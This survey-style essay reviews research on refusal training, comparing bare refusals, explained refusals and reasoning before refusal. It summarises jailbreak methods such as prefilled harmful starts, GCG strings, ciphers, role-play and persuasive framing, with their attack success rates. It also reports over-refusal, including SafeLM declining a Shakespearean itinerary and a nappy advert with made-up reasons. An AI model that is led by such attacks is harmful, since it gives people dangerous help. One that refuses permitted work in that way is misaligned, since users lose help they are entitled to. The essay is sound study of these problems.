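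The RefuseWeb step also cannot show that explained refusals are better than bare ones. The model without RefuseWeb had no added refusals of any kind, so the 8.5-point drop is the combined effect of the refusal statements, the reasons, the alternatives and the extra conversations about harm. Bare refusals alone might have lowered the rate by less than that, or by more.

Moral Education comes closer to testing the effect of reasons, because it adds explanations to a corpus that already contains refusals of the same harms. But it also presents each harm a second time and in a new format. To separate these effects, Maini and colleagues would have needed to train another model on each RefuseWeb conversation twice, or on neutral articles about the same subjects. The rewritten documents give some further evidence that reasons help, since they bring the rate 5.2 points below that of raw web text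 without demonstrating refusals. But they replaced harmful originals, so training on them also reduced the model's exposure to harmful text.

The largest single fall came from the harm tags and guided decoding, which involve no explanation. This comparison is not quite fair to the lessons, because guided decoding changes how the model generates every reply. But it shows that harmful pretraining text can be useful without giving the model reasons. When Maini and colleagues added the tags only during fine-tuning, attack success after GSM8K was about 30 per cent, almost four times the rate when the tags were in the pretraining text.

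### Over-refusal and outside tests of SafeLM

An improvement against attacks is less impressive if the model also refuses harmless requests. Maini and colleagues mention a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal in their introduction but report none in their results. They gave the models 300 harmless prompts from PHTest and had GPT-4o-mini sort the replies into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. By this measure, safety pretraining made the model more helpful, if anything.

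Guided decoding may account for some of the difference. When Sam and colleagues tested it on ordinary requests, models first trained on the tags early in pretraining refused slightly more often than models first trained on them later. With ordinary sampling, in which the model draws each word from its most likely options, the first group refused slightly less often.

Two other groups have since tested the released SafeLM assistant, and both found more over-refusal than Maini and colleagues' results suggest. Li and colleagues gave it 300 requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. GPT-5.4-mini judged 266 of its replies helpful, compared with 281 for their own standard model. SafeLM also scored 13 per cent on a test of following precise instructions, while the standard model scored 27 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute both results to over-refusal, although a drop of that size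 on the second test could have other causes, such as the fine-tuning data.

Minder and colleagues measured over-refusal with OR-Bench and XSTest, whose prompts are harder because they resemble harmful ones. SafeLM refused 33.2 per cent of the benign prompts. Minder and colleagues then fine-tuned SafeLM's base model on their own conversations, which lowered over-refusal to 17.3 per cent. About half of SafeLM's over-refusal therefore came from its fine-tuning rather than from the explained refusals in its pretraining data. The remaining rate is close to the 13.6 to 17.2 per cent of Minder and colleagues' own models, which were not trained on RefuseWeb. However, attacks on the newly fine-tuned model succeeded more often.

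Some of SafeLM's needless refusals include a reason and an alternative. In Li and colleagues' test, a user asked for a travel itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style, without commas. SafeLM refused on the grounds that the style was "not a culturally appropriate or historically accurate way to plan a trip", and suggested making a more appropriate plan. Another user asked for an advertisement for a comfortable nappy. SafeLM objected to advertising products, particularly children's products, and offered parenting tips instead.

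These replies decline, give a reason and suggest an alternative, as RefuseWeb's rules require, but the reasons make no sense. The model has evidently learned what an explained refusal looks like without learning when a reason applies. Fine-tuning could have taught the same pattern, so RefuseWeb may not be responsible. The two examples, which Li and colleagues chose as failures, do not show how often SafeLM gives reasons like these, but they do show that a model can produce a reason to fit a refusal it has already begun. This is the problem with putting the reason after the apology.

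SafeLM also did little to resist an attacker who wrote the beginning of its reply. When Li and colleagues supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer, SafeLM gave harmful help 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 64.2 per cent for their standard model. The earlier work on shallow safety training would predict this, because RefuseWeb's refusals begin at the start of a reply and never interrupt a harmful one. The comparison is rough, since the standard model saw about a sixth as much pretraining text and was fine-tuned differently, with some examples of recovering from a harmful start. But it provides no evidence that pretraining on reasons enabled the model to stop once it had begun to comply.

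### When to add the explained text

Maini and colleagues modelled their corpus on the stages of a child's upbringing, but included the rewritten documents, refusals and lessons all from the start of training. Sam and colleagues tested whether introducing such material in stages would work better.

They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. The models used the same sources but differed in when the safety text began. One was trained on it from the start. Two others were trained only on documents scoring 0 for the first 20 or 60 per cent of their training, then switched to the mixture with rewritten documents, refusals and moral lessons. The last model, labelled 100 per cent, was trained only on safe documents. Sam and colleagues also trained versions with and without the harm tags, and tested the models as base models, as assistants and after benign fine-tuning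 on GSM8K.

The table gives the starting points that led to the lowest attack success. In the last row, the attacker uses a search procedure called GCG to find a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Guided decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | After 20% or 60% | From the start |
| Assistant | After 20% or 60% | From the start |
| After benign fine-tuning | After about 20% | From the start |
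| Attack with optimized text | Little difference | After 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, starting with a period of safe text seems to help. Sam and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that a model might learn general language and facts during this period, which the safety text then builds on. Guided decoding works best when the tags are present from the beginning of training, presumably because the model has had longer to associate them with harmful text. That advantage disappears when the attacker optimizes a string against the model, which is a reason not to treat any single starting point as the safest.

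Sam and colleagues found small differences in over-refusal on the Alpaca requests. With ordinary sampling, models that first saw safety text at 0 or 20 per cent of the way through pretraining answered slightly more requests than models that saw it later. With guided decoding, the models that started earlier refused modestly more, but their answers were more often helpful. Starting early did not reduce general ability. The average score across seven benchmarks was 37.2 per cent for the model given safety text from the beginning, 36.7 and 35.6 for those that started at 20 and 60 per cent, and 36.1 for the model trained only on safe text.

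Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models introduced to safety text later are also trained on less of it, which is a confound. A model that starts 20 per cent of the way through training has 480 billion tokens left, while one that starts at 60 per cent has 240 billion. The researchers point out that more safety text did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity cannot be the whole explanation. It could still explain part of the pattern, for example if a moderate amount of safety text works better than a little or a lot. Settling this would require training every model on the same number of safety tokens, packed into a shorter period for those that start later.

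The study also cannot show when refusals in particular should appear. Sam and colleagues changed the timing of the rewritten documents, refusals and moral lessons together, so any of them might explain the benefit of a delay. The error ranges in their charts for ordinary sampling seem to come from sampling replies five times from the same trained model, since they report no variation for guided decoding, where the same model always gives the same reply. The ranges show little about how much a second pretraining run would differ.

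Minder and colleagues studied timing with another kind of text, short first-person comments written to match a list of principles, which they inserted into about 10 per cent of their pretraining documents. Their largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Comments that appeared only at the end of pretraining made the models at least as resistant to jailbreaks as comments that appeared throughout. This agrees with Sam and colleagues' finding that safety text need not come first to protect against attacks. Their results fit less well with the idea that lessons learned in pretraining outlast later training. After the assistants were trained on 60,000 chemistry-education examples, attack success on plain harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and early comments gave no clear protection.

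SafeLM's resistance to benign fine-tuning may therefore depend on its particular corpus, or on the choice of GSM8K. Minder and colleagues also found an easy remedy: mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought attack success back to about 2 per cent for every model, including those with no comments in pretraining. Developers who control later fine-tuning may benefit more from adding such examples than from rewriting web text for pretraining, but those who release a model's weights can't control how others fine-tune it.

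### No test of bare refusals in pretraining

As of December 2026, no published pretraining experiment appears to compare a model trained on bare refusals with an otherwise identical one trained on explained refusals. Kim and Kim ran a comparison of this kind in fine-tuning, but SafeLM and the timing study used explained refusals throughout. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead varies whether an AI in synthetic documents acts well or badly.

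Li and colleagues compared bare labels with labels that had some text attached. They split their pretraining documents into short segments and followed each one with a verdict, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category of harm. In another version, they added a hint of about 15 words that summarized the next segment but gave no reason for the verdict. Before any fine-tuning, 9.9 per cent of a standard base model's completions were harmful, compared with 2.9 per cent for the model trained with verdicts alone and 1.0 per cent for the model trained with verdicts and hints. When Li and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful reply to the finished assistants, the version with verdicts alone gave harmful help 7.5 per cent of the time and the version with hints 0.3 per cent.

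Extra text can therefore improve resistance to attack even when it does not explain the harm, so SafeLM's gains may not come from its reasons. The hints did not make the resistance more durable, however. After benign fine-tuning on data without verdicts, attack success rose to 20.8 per cent in the version with verdicts alone and 33.5 per cent in the version with hints.

Minder and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of giving reasons for refusal. Using 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, they compared their standard comments with a version that included rationales for refusing. The rationales helped the models choose the safer option in moral dilemmas involving AI, but made them worse at following the written principles and less resistant to jailbreaks. Both versions contained comments on values, so neither was equivalent to a bare refusal. These mixed results are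 still the best available evidence on the effect of adding refusal rationales to pretraining.

The missing comparison could use existing data. RefuseWeb is public, so a researcher could cut each refusal after the sentence that declines and pretrain a second model on the shortened conversations, adding ordinary text to keep the amount of training equal. A third model could be pretrained on full-length refusals with reasons taken from other conversations. All the models would need the same fine-tuning, preferably with few explained refusals, because otherwise they would all learn to give reasons at that stage and the difference might disappear.

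Cost may be one reason nobody has done it. Sam and colleagues used 32 H100 processors for six to seven days per pretraining run, or roughly 4,600 to 5,400 processor-hours. A run on 100 billion tokens, the amount Minder and colleagues used for their smaller models, would take about a sixth of that, or 770 to 900 processor-hours. Many university groups could afford this, but the smaller runs may miss effects that appear only with more training. Minder and colleagues found that the advantage of early comments in moral dilemmas grew from about 4 points with their smaller models to 19 points with their larger ones.

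## Fine-tuning with the apology, the reason, or both

Bare and explained refusals have been compared directly in fine-tuning but not in pretraining. Kim and Kim trained the same models on the same harmful requests and changed only the replies, which they took from an earlier experiment. That experiment found that a model needs few refusals to become safer and that too many make it refuse harmless questions.

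### A few hundred refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) started with 2,000 questions that testers had written to provoke a chatbot into misbehaving. They used GPT-3.5 to write a safe reply to each question, in most cases a refusal, and to rewrite each question as a command, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. Bianchi and colleagues then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned three base models, which behaved similarly.

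The models' replies to harmful requests became safer with as few as 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 made a large difference. General ability hardly changed. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, LLaMA 7B scored 79.65 per cent without safety examples and 79.33 per cent with 2,000. But the model trained on 2,000 refused more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest.

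The model over-refused even though most of its training refusals gave reasons, which were often generic. For example, the refusal to help with the burglary mentions the law and advises the user to "always follow ethical and legal guidelines". Bianchi and colleagues did not train a model on bare refusals, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the reasons made over-refusal better or worse. They suspected that the training data contained too few harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

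They also found that models trained on harmful questions complied with harmful commands more often than models trained on commands did, as one would expect if refusal had come to depend partly on the grammar of the request.

Newer models show the same trade-off. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment using 1,000 safety examples with replies written by GPT-4o. After training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B resisted more than 90 per cent of harmful requests, but refused more than 20 per cent of harmless look-alikes. The probability of refusing rose for both kinds of request together during training. In a smaller Qwen model, the probability of refusing ordinary requests also reached about 10 per cent before training ended.

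One cause is that harmful requests consist mostly of harmless words. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video. Training a model to refuse this also teaches it to refuse "Can you help me" and "create a video". To measure this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. A Llama 3 model refused about 4 per cent of the cleaned-up requests before safety training and 71 per cent afterwards, even though harmless examples carried four fifths of the weight in the loss.

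Xue and colleagues then trained the model to answer 248 of the cleaned-up requests, instead of training it on about 22,000 ordinary instructions. Its refusals of everyday questions fell from 57 to 21 per cent and its refusals of maths problems from 96 to 1 per cent, while attack success on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4 to 8.0 per cent. The gain would probably be smaller in a model fit for release, which would refuse far fewer maths problems to begin with. But the experiment shows that developers can reduce over-refusal without changing the refusals in the training data.

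### Same requests, different replies

Kim and Kim instead kept the requests the same and changed the replies. They sampled 256 harmful requests from Bianchi and colleagues' data and had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite every reply as one refusal statement followed by at least two sentences of reasons. The same model then edited this standard version to produce six others, keeping the original wording where possible. One kept only the statement and another only the rationale. Two moved the statement to the middle or the end, and two made the rationale request-specific or generic.

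Each training set also contained the same 1,024 ordinary instructions, so safety examples made up a fifth of the data. In Bianchi and colleagues' mixture with 1,000 safety examples, the share was about 5 per cent. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models because models already trained as assistants have learned to refuse, which would make the comparison less clear. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B.

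Fine-tuning on refusals that gave a reason after a stock apology made over-refusal worse, but replacing the apology with a reason greatly reduced it. On XSTest's safe questions, the Llama model trained on bare refusals answered 48 per cent, while the one trained on the usual explained refusals, with both apology and reason, answered only 39 per cent. Without the apology, the same reasons raised the rate to 71 per cent, and request-specific reasons raised it to 80 per cent.

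In Kim and Kim's example, a user asks how to blow up a balloon. The model trained on explained refusals apologizes, says it can't give information that might cause harm, and recommends care when handling balloons. The model trained on rationales alone explains how to inflate one. The first model's reason fits its apology but not the user's question, as in some of SafeLM's needless refusals.

The table combines XSTest's safe questions with OKTest and gives the share of all 550 look-alikes that each model answered.

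| Replies in the training data | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only (bare refusal) | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Statement, then rationale (explained refusal) | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Statement in the middle of the rationale | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Statement after the rationale | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| One of 15 varied statements, then rationale | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
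| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Rationale only | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| First sentence of the rationale only | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Generic rationale only | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Request-specific rationale only | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Bare refusals did slightly better than explained ones in three of the four models, all but Qwen. Rationale-only replies beat both in every model, by 14 to 29 points.

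### Why the apology does damage

Safety data nearly always puts the apology first, and *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) identifies this "refusal position bias" as the reason models fail to refuse later in a reply. Kim and Kim's results suggest that the bias also causes over-refusal. Moving the apology from the beginning of the reply to the end made all four models answer more look-alikes. This change alone closed about a third of the gap between explained refusals and rationale-only replies for Mistral and Gemma, and about two thirds for Llama and Qwen.

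A fixed opening can reduce answers to look-alikes even if it isn't a refusal. With "Thank you for asking!" in place of the apology, Mistral answered no more look-alikes than it had with the apology, and Llama's answer rate rose by only 5 points. A polite phrase that appears only before warnings can evidently become a cue to give one. Qwen was much less affected. Its answer rate was only 6 points lower than with rationale-only replies, so the effect of a fixed opening depends on the model.

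If repeating the same apology is the problem, varying it should help. Using fifteen phrasings, some formal and some sympathetic, raised the share of look-alikes answered by 15 points in Llama, 11 in Mistral and 8 in Qwen, but did not raise it in Gemma. It also raised compliance with harmful requests on AdvBench, from 1 to 10 per cent in Mistral and from 1 to 6 per cent in Gemma. Kim and Kim varied the apology only in replies that also gave reasons, so it is still unclear how much this would help in bare refusals.

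Reply length explains little of the difference. The one-sentence rationales were about as short as the bare refusals, yet models trained on the rationales answered 12 to 32 percentage points more of the look-alike prompts. Models trained on the longest replies, which contained both the statement and the rationale, were among the worst.

The content of the reason matters too. Request-specific rationales did better than generic ones by 9 to 15 points, and Gemma did hardly better with generic rationales than with bare refusals (0.58 against 0.54). This fits the prediction from the training loss. But Kim and Kim's request-specific versions also repeat the request's own words, sometimes in every sentence, so copying may explain part of the benefit. They did not run the test with swapped reasons, which would help show whether it does.

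### What the apology attaches to

Kim and Kim tested whether models learn to associate apologies with particular words, using five that sound dangerous: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. They trained five versions of each model on rationale-only replies, adding the apology in each version only to the 51 or so replies whose requests contained one of the words. They then asked 50 harmless questions about each word.

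For Llama, the version with apologies on "shoot" answered 72 per cent of the harmless questions containing that word, down from 88 per cent without any apologies. For "steal" the rate fell from 64 to 52 per cent, and for "kill" from 82 to 76 per cent, a difference of only three questions. The other versions showed no drops like these on those three words, so the model seems to link the apology to the word it appears with.

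The results for "money" were different. Without any apologies in the training data, the model answered 60 per cent of the money questions. It answered 36 per cent when the apologies followed requests about money, and 42 per cent when they followed requests about drugs, killing, stealing or shooting. Most of the drop therefore came from having apologies in the data at all, although Kim and Kim describe the effect as specific to the chosen word. About 50 apologies among 1,280 training examples were enough to cause the drop.

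Two further measurements look at how the models choose their first token. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens:

H = − Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary. H is zero when the model is certain of one token and about 1.1 when it splits its probability equally among three. On AdvBench's harmful requests, the first-token entropy was 0.04 for the Llama model trained on explained refusals and 1.11 for the one trained on rationales alone.

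Much of that gap follows from the training data, since one set of replies nearly always begins with an apology and the other begins in many ways. The results for XSTest's safe questions, which resemble harmful ones, are more informative. The explained-refusal model refused most of these questions, yet the openings of its replies were more predictable there than on ordinary instructions, with an entropy of 0.25 compared with 0.62.

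Kim and Kim also blanked out one word of the request at a time and measured how much the entropy changed, to find which words the first token depended on. They sorted the results for 79 look-alikes from XSTest by hand. In the rationale-only model, the influential words carried the meaning of the question in 78 cases. In the explained-refusal model, they carried the meaning in only 7 cases, were risky-sounding in 48 and were irrelevant in 24. Kim and Kim relied on their own judgement to separate meaningful words from risky ones, but a few borderline cases are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

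### Harmful requests

Answering more harmless look-alikes is an improvement only if the model doesn't also answer more harmful requests. All three main kinds of training reply worked well on plainly harmful requests. The Llama models complied with 2 or 3 per cent of AdvBench requests. On MaliciousInstruct, the rationale-only model complied with 6 per cent and the other two with 2 per cent, a difference of four requests out of 100.

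Similar gaps appear in the appendix. When Kim and Kim doubled the number of safety examples, the rationale-only Mistral model complied with 12 per cent of MaliciousInstruct requests, compared with 3 per cent for the model trained on explained refusals. For Gemma the figures were 11 and 6 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B judged these replies. When GPT-5.1 judged the replies from the main experiment, the compliance rates for the rationale-only Llama and Mistral models were 2 per cent and zero, and the gaps disappeared. Kim and Kim did not have GPT-5.1 judge the replies from models trained on the larger sets, so the 12 per cent might reflect a real weakness or a disagreement between the judges over replies that discuss a crime without refusing.

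The results are different for disguised requests. Kim and Kim used SORRY-Bench, two standard sets of harmful requests (HarmBench and JailbreakBench), and WildJailbreak, which is built from tricks people have tried on real chatbots. The table gives the average compliance rate over the four, where lower is better.

| Replies in the training data | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
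| Bare refusal | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Explained refusal | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Rationale only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Three of the four models were least safe when trained on bare refusals, and Mistral gave well over 1.5 times as many harmful answers as it did when trained on refusals with reasons. Adding an apology to the reason made almost no difference to safety. In these experiments, the reasons account for most of the resistance to disguised requests, and the apology at the start accounts for most of the over-refusal. Testing only plain harmful requests would have shown neither effect, because every model was close to perfect on them.

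None of the three kinds of fine-tuning reduced general ability. The Llama models scored between 53.3 and 54.1 per cent on average across six standard benchmarks.

### More data and other model sizes

With more training data, explained refusals no longer cause more over-refusal than bare ones. Kim and Kim repeated the experiment with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. The table gives the share of look-alikes answered at the smallest and largest sizes.

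| Model | Bare, 256 | Explained, 256 | Rationale only, 256 | Bare, 2,048 | Explained, 2,048 | Rationale only, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Mistral | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Gemma | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Qwen | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

With 1,024 or more examples, explained refusals beat bare ones in all four models. Performance with bare refusals deteriorated quickly, perhaps because the training data repeated much the same sentence thousands of times. Llama's rationale-only model hardly changed.

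At 2,048 examples, however, refusals outnumber ordinary instructions two to one, whereas they make up about 4 per cent of Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning data. Kim and Kim varied the number of refusals and their share of the data together, and no run combined a large number with a small share, so it is hard to tell which of the two made bare refusals worse.

Model size does not determine whether bare or explained refusals work better either. Kim and Kim also trained four more models with 256 safety examples. Explained refusals did better than bare ones in Gemma 2B, Qwen 3B and Llama 70B, but worse in Qwen 72B. Across all eight models, each kind of refusal did better in four. Rationale-only replies did better than both in every model, and the four extra models trained on them answered 69 to 76 per cent of look-alikes. Kim and Kim give no figures for repeated training runs, so some of the smaller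 gaps between bare and explained refusals may be due to chance.

All these models are also some way from a finished product. Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 83 per cent of the look-alikes and complied with 7 per cent of AdvBench prompts. Every version that Kim and Kim trained from the same base model with 256 safety examples answered fewer look-alikes. Mistral's released assistant complied with 69 per cent of AdvBench prompts. The companies do not publish their training data, so the comparison can't show which parts of it helped.

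### Judges, and replies that never say no

Kim and Kim's strict judge for look-alikes counted any reply with a refusal, disclaimer or ethical caution as a refusal, even if the requested help came afterwards. One model, asked how to shoot a goal in football, apologized for having no physical abilities and then gave some tips. Kim and Kim count this as a failure, though the tips might have been useful to someone who wanted to practise. Models trained to apologize are more likely to produce such replies, so part of their measured over-refusal may be unnecessary apologies rather than withheld help.

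The check against human raters covered only replies from a rationale-only model, which seldom apologizes. GPT-5.1 gave the same ordering on look-alikes, but it followed the same strict instructions. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic language and wordiness can shift a language model's verdicts when judging safety by more than the real difference between the models under test. This is a concern here because Kim and Kim varied the presence of an apology.

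It is also debatable whether a rationale-only reply is a refusal. Under Xie and colleagues' rule it is, and it tells the user more than "I can't help with that" does. But someone who asks for instructions and gets a paragraph about the law has to work out that the model has declined rather than misunderstood. Kim and Kim tested only single requests, so their results don't show whether a model that never states a refusal will still decline when the user asks again.

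Searches for stock refusal phrases also give misleading results here. Xue and colleagues use such a search to count successful attacks, and it would rate a rationale-only model as almost completely unsafe even if the model withheld help every time. Anyone who adopts this kind of training data would have to replace such tests with a judge that reads the whole reply.

Putting the statement last is a possible compromise. The reply still includes a refusal, and the models answered 7 to 16 percentage points more of the look-alikes than with the statement first. Compliance on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct stayed at 4 per cent or below in all four models.

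### Refusals without paired training

Kim and Kim also got the effect without fine-tuning, by putting a few worked examples in base models' prompts. Three of the examples were harmful requests with refusals. When these refusals gave only reasons, Llama answered 83 per cent of look-alikes, compared with 61 per cent for bare refusals and 59 per cent for explained ones. The apology can therefore do harm without any change to the weights, because a base model continues the pattern in its prompt, even when only three examples set it.

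In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained base models on replies without the requests that prompted them. (Two of the three later wrote *Refuse without Refusal*.) The loss became − Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁), with no request x to condition on. They mixed 1,000 ordinary replies with up to 500 of Bianchi and colleagues' explained refusals.

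Many models learned to refuse harmful requests anyway. With Alpaca replies as the ordinary data, Gemma 2 9B refused 42 per cent of harmful requests without any added refusals and 88 per cent with 500 added refusals. When trained on requests and refusals together, it refused 92 per cent. Other models did less well, with Llama 3.1 8B reaching 62 per cent compared with 91 per cent for paired training, and Gemma 2 2B reaching 45 per cent compared with 90 per cent. The models refused XSTest's safe questions no more often than with paired training, except for Gemma 2 9B, which refused 32 per cent compared with 28 per cent.

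These models must have matched the refusals to harmful requests using what they had learned in pretraining. The reasons may have helped, because a refusal that mentions violence towards animals reveals much more about the kind of request it answers than a bare refusal does. An, Kim and Kim used only explained refusals, so they could not measure how far the models relied on the reasons.

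## Fine-tuning models to reason before they refuse

Most explained refusals give the reason only after the decision. Developers can reverse the order by training a model to write out its reasoning before deciding whether to help. They can also hide the reasoning from the user, so a one-line refusal may be based on several paragraphs of reasoning about the request.

The loss shows what the new order changes. Let x be the request, r the reason and y the refusal statement. For an explained refusal that opens with the apology,

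loss = − log p(y | x) − log p(r | x, y)

and for one that opens with the reasoning,

loss = − log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

When a model answers before reasoning, it has to choose its answer from the request alone. When it reasons first, training can teach it to base a refusal on that reasoning. Unlike the rationale-only replies that Kim and Kim tested, these reason-first replies usually still state a refusal. Reasoning first also creates new ways to fail, because a model can misjudge the request in its reasoning, or recognize that it should refuse and then help anyway.

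### Deliberative alignment

The best-known version of this design comes from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how the company trained its o-series models. These models write a chain of thought before they reply. The training has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Show the model a safety-related request together with the part of OpenAI's policy that covers it, and have it write its reasoning and a reply. A second model, which also sees the policy, filters out poor results.
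3. Delete the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the rest, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason from it unprompted.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the second model scores new replies against the policy.

Older methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI also used written rules, but only to produce the training labels, so the model never learned their text. OpenAI argues that a model trained on labelled examples has to infer the policy from them, which takes a lot of data and leaves the boundary between answering and refusing in the wrong place. Bare refusals have the same problem, since many different rules could explain the same refusals.

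In OpenAI's worked example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask how to take payments that the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the message, recognizes an attempt to trick it and goes through the relevant policy. It then replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." The user sees a bare refusal, although the method's training text is full of request-specific reasons. A survey of visible replies would therefore wrongly class the model as one trained on bare refusals.

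OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also over-refused less on XSTest. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasoning. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the attacks in these tests were developed before models reasoned about policy, so attackers might still find ones that target the reasoning. Researchers who study midtraining now use deliberative alignment as a baseline.

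### Safety Reasoning with Guidelines

Wang and colleagues, who argue that direct refusals teach models shortcuts, compared reasoning before refusal with a control. They used 5,000 harmful requests from a publicly available safety dataset and 30,000 ordinary ones, and also ran a smaller version with 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests. They gave GPT-4o each harmful request with guidelines to break the problem into steps, reflect regularly, score each step for safety from 0 to 1, and check the lowest score before answering. These guidelines are the same for every request, whereas OpenAI's policies prescribe a response to each category of request, such as fraud.

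Llama 3.1 8B Instruct then checked whether the reasoning followed the guidelines, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 checked that the reply was a refusal. Wang and colleagues deleted the guidelines from the prompts and fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 base models on the reasoning and the reply together. At test time they hid the reasoning and scored only the reply.

The control models were trained on the same harmful requests, paired with GPT-4o refusals that had no preceding reasoning. The table gives attack success rates, with the number of test prompts in brackets. The plain test requests came from different collections than the training requests.

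| Test prompts | 8B, refusal only | 8B, reasoning first | 70B, refusal only | 70B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (200) | 3.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Role-play prompts shared online (200) | 45.5% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests posed as coded messages (200) | 58.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Requests put in the past tense (100) | 50.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
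| Persuasive or fictional framing (50) | 92.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |
| Repeated rewriting by another model (50) | 96.0% | 68.0% | 94.0% | 58.0% |

There was little room for improvement on plain requests. On the five kinds of disguised request, reasoning before answering lowered attack success by an average of 42 percentage points in the smaller model and 50 in the larger. More data did not reliably help the refusal-only models. Going from 800 to 5,000 harmful examples raised the refusal-only 8B model's failure rate from 31.5 to 45.5 per cent on role-play prompts and from 84 to 92 per cent on persuasive ones. With more data, the reasoning model improved on every disguise that Wang and colleagues tested at both dataset sizes, but with only 800 examples it failed on 72 per cent of the persuasive prompts.

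Wang and colleagues also repeated their lenient sampling test, which counts an attack as a failure if any one of many replies is safe. The 8B refusal-only model gave no safe reply in 64 tries on 32 per cent of the persuasive prompts, compared with 4 per cent for the reasoning model. The refusal-only model's result weakens the claim that refusal-trained models already have the knowledge they need.

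The control was trained on the same harmful requests and with the same settings as the reasoning model, but its replies are much shorter. The harmless data probably differed as well. At the 8B size, the reasoning model scored 67 per cent on GSM8K's maths problems and the control scored 8 per cent. Refusals can hardly explain a gap that large, so the reasoning model must have practised step-by-step thinking on ordinary requests too. Some of its resistance may come from that practice rather than from reasons about harm. Llama Guard 3 both selected the training replies and judged the tests, which might also favour the reasoning model.

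The results depended heavily on the quality of the reasoning. When a distilled DeepSeek R1 model wrote the reasoning instead of GPT-4o, the 8B model gave harmful answers to 18 per cent of plain requests, about five times the rate of the refusal-only control. Adding guidelines on the user's intent, role-play and cultural context cut this to 2 per cent. A trained model could also use a new guideline at test time. When a guideline about role-play was placed before each request, the success rate of attacks that repeatedly rewrote the request fell from 68 to 14 per cent in the 8B reasoning model but stayed at 96 per cent in the control.

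The evidence on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones is thinner. The reasoning model scored 92 per cent on XSTest's over-refusal test and Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 95, but Wang and colleagues did not report a score for the refusal-only control. Two other methods, which adjust a model's internal activations, were more effective against persuasive prompts. Starting from the same Llama assistant, they cut attack success to 4 and 2 per cent, compared with 26 for reasoning first. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the gap and expect reinforcement learning, which they did not try, to narrow it.

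### Think-Before-Refusal

*Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence on look-alikes. Si and colleagues first asked finished chat models to explain each question step by step before answering. Llama 3 8B then answered 94 per cent of XSTest's safe questions, up from 86, and Gemma 7B answered 68 per cent, up from 52. Compliance with XSTest's unsafe questions stayed at 2 per cent or below. These models could evidently tell many look-alikes from harmful requests but did not do so when they answered straight away.

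Si and colleagues then fine-tuned 15 base models, with between 2 and 70 billion parameters, on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests. Each harmful request got a short reflection followed by a standard refusal, while the ordinary instructions got no reflection. In one version the base model wrote its own reflections, and in the other GPT-4 wrote them. The control used the same 2,000 requests and refusals without reflections. The table shows compliance rates averaged over the 15 models.

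| Test set | No reflection | Model's own reflection | GPT-4's reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe questions | 74% | 85% | 91% |
| OR-Bench, hard look-alikes | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| XSTest, unsafe questions | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| MaliciousInstruct, harmful requests | 4% | 6% | 4% |

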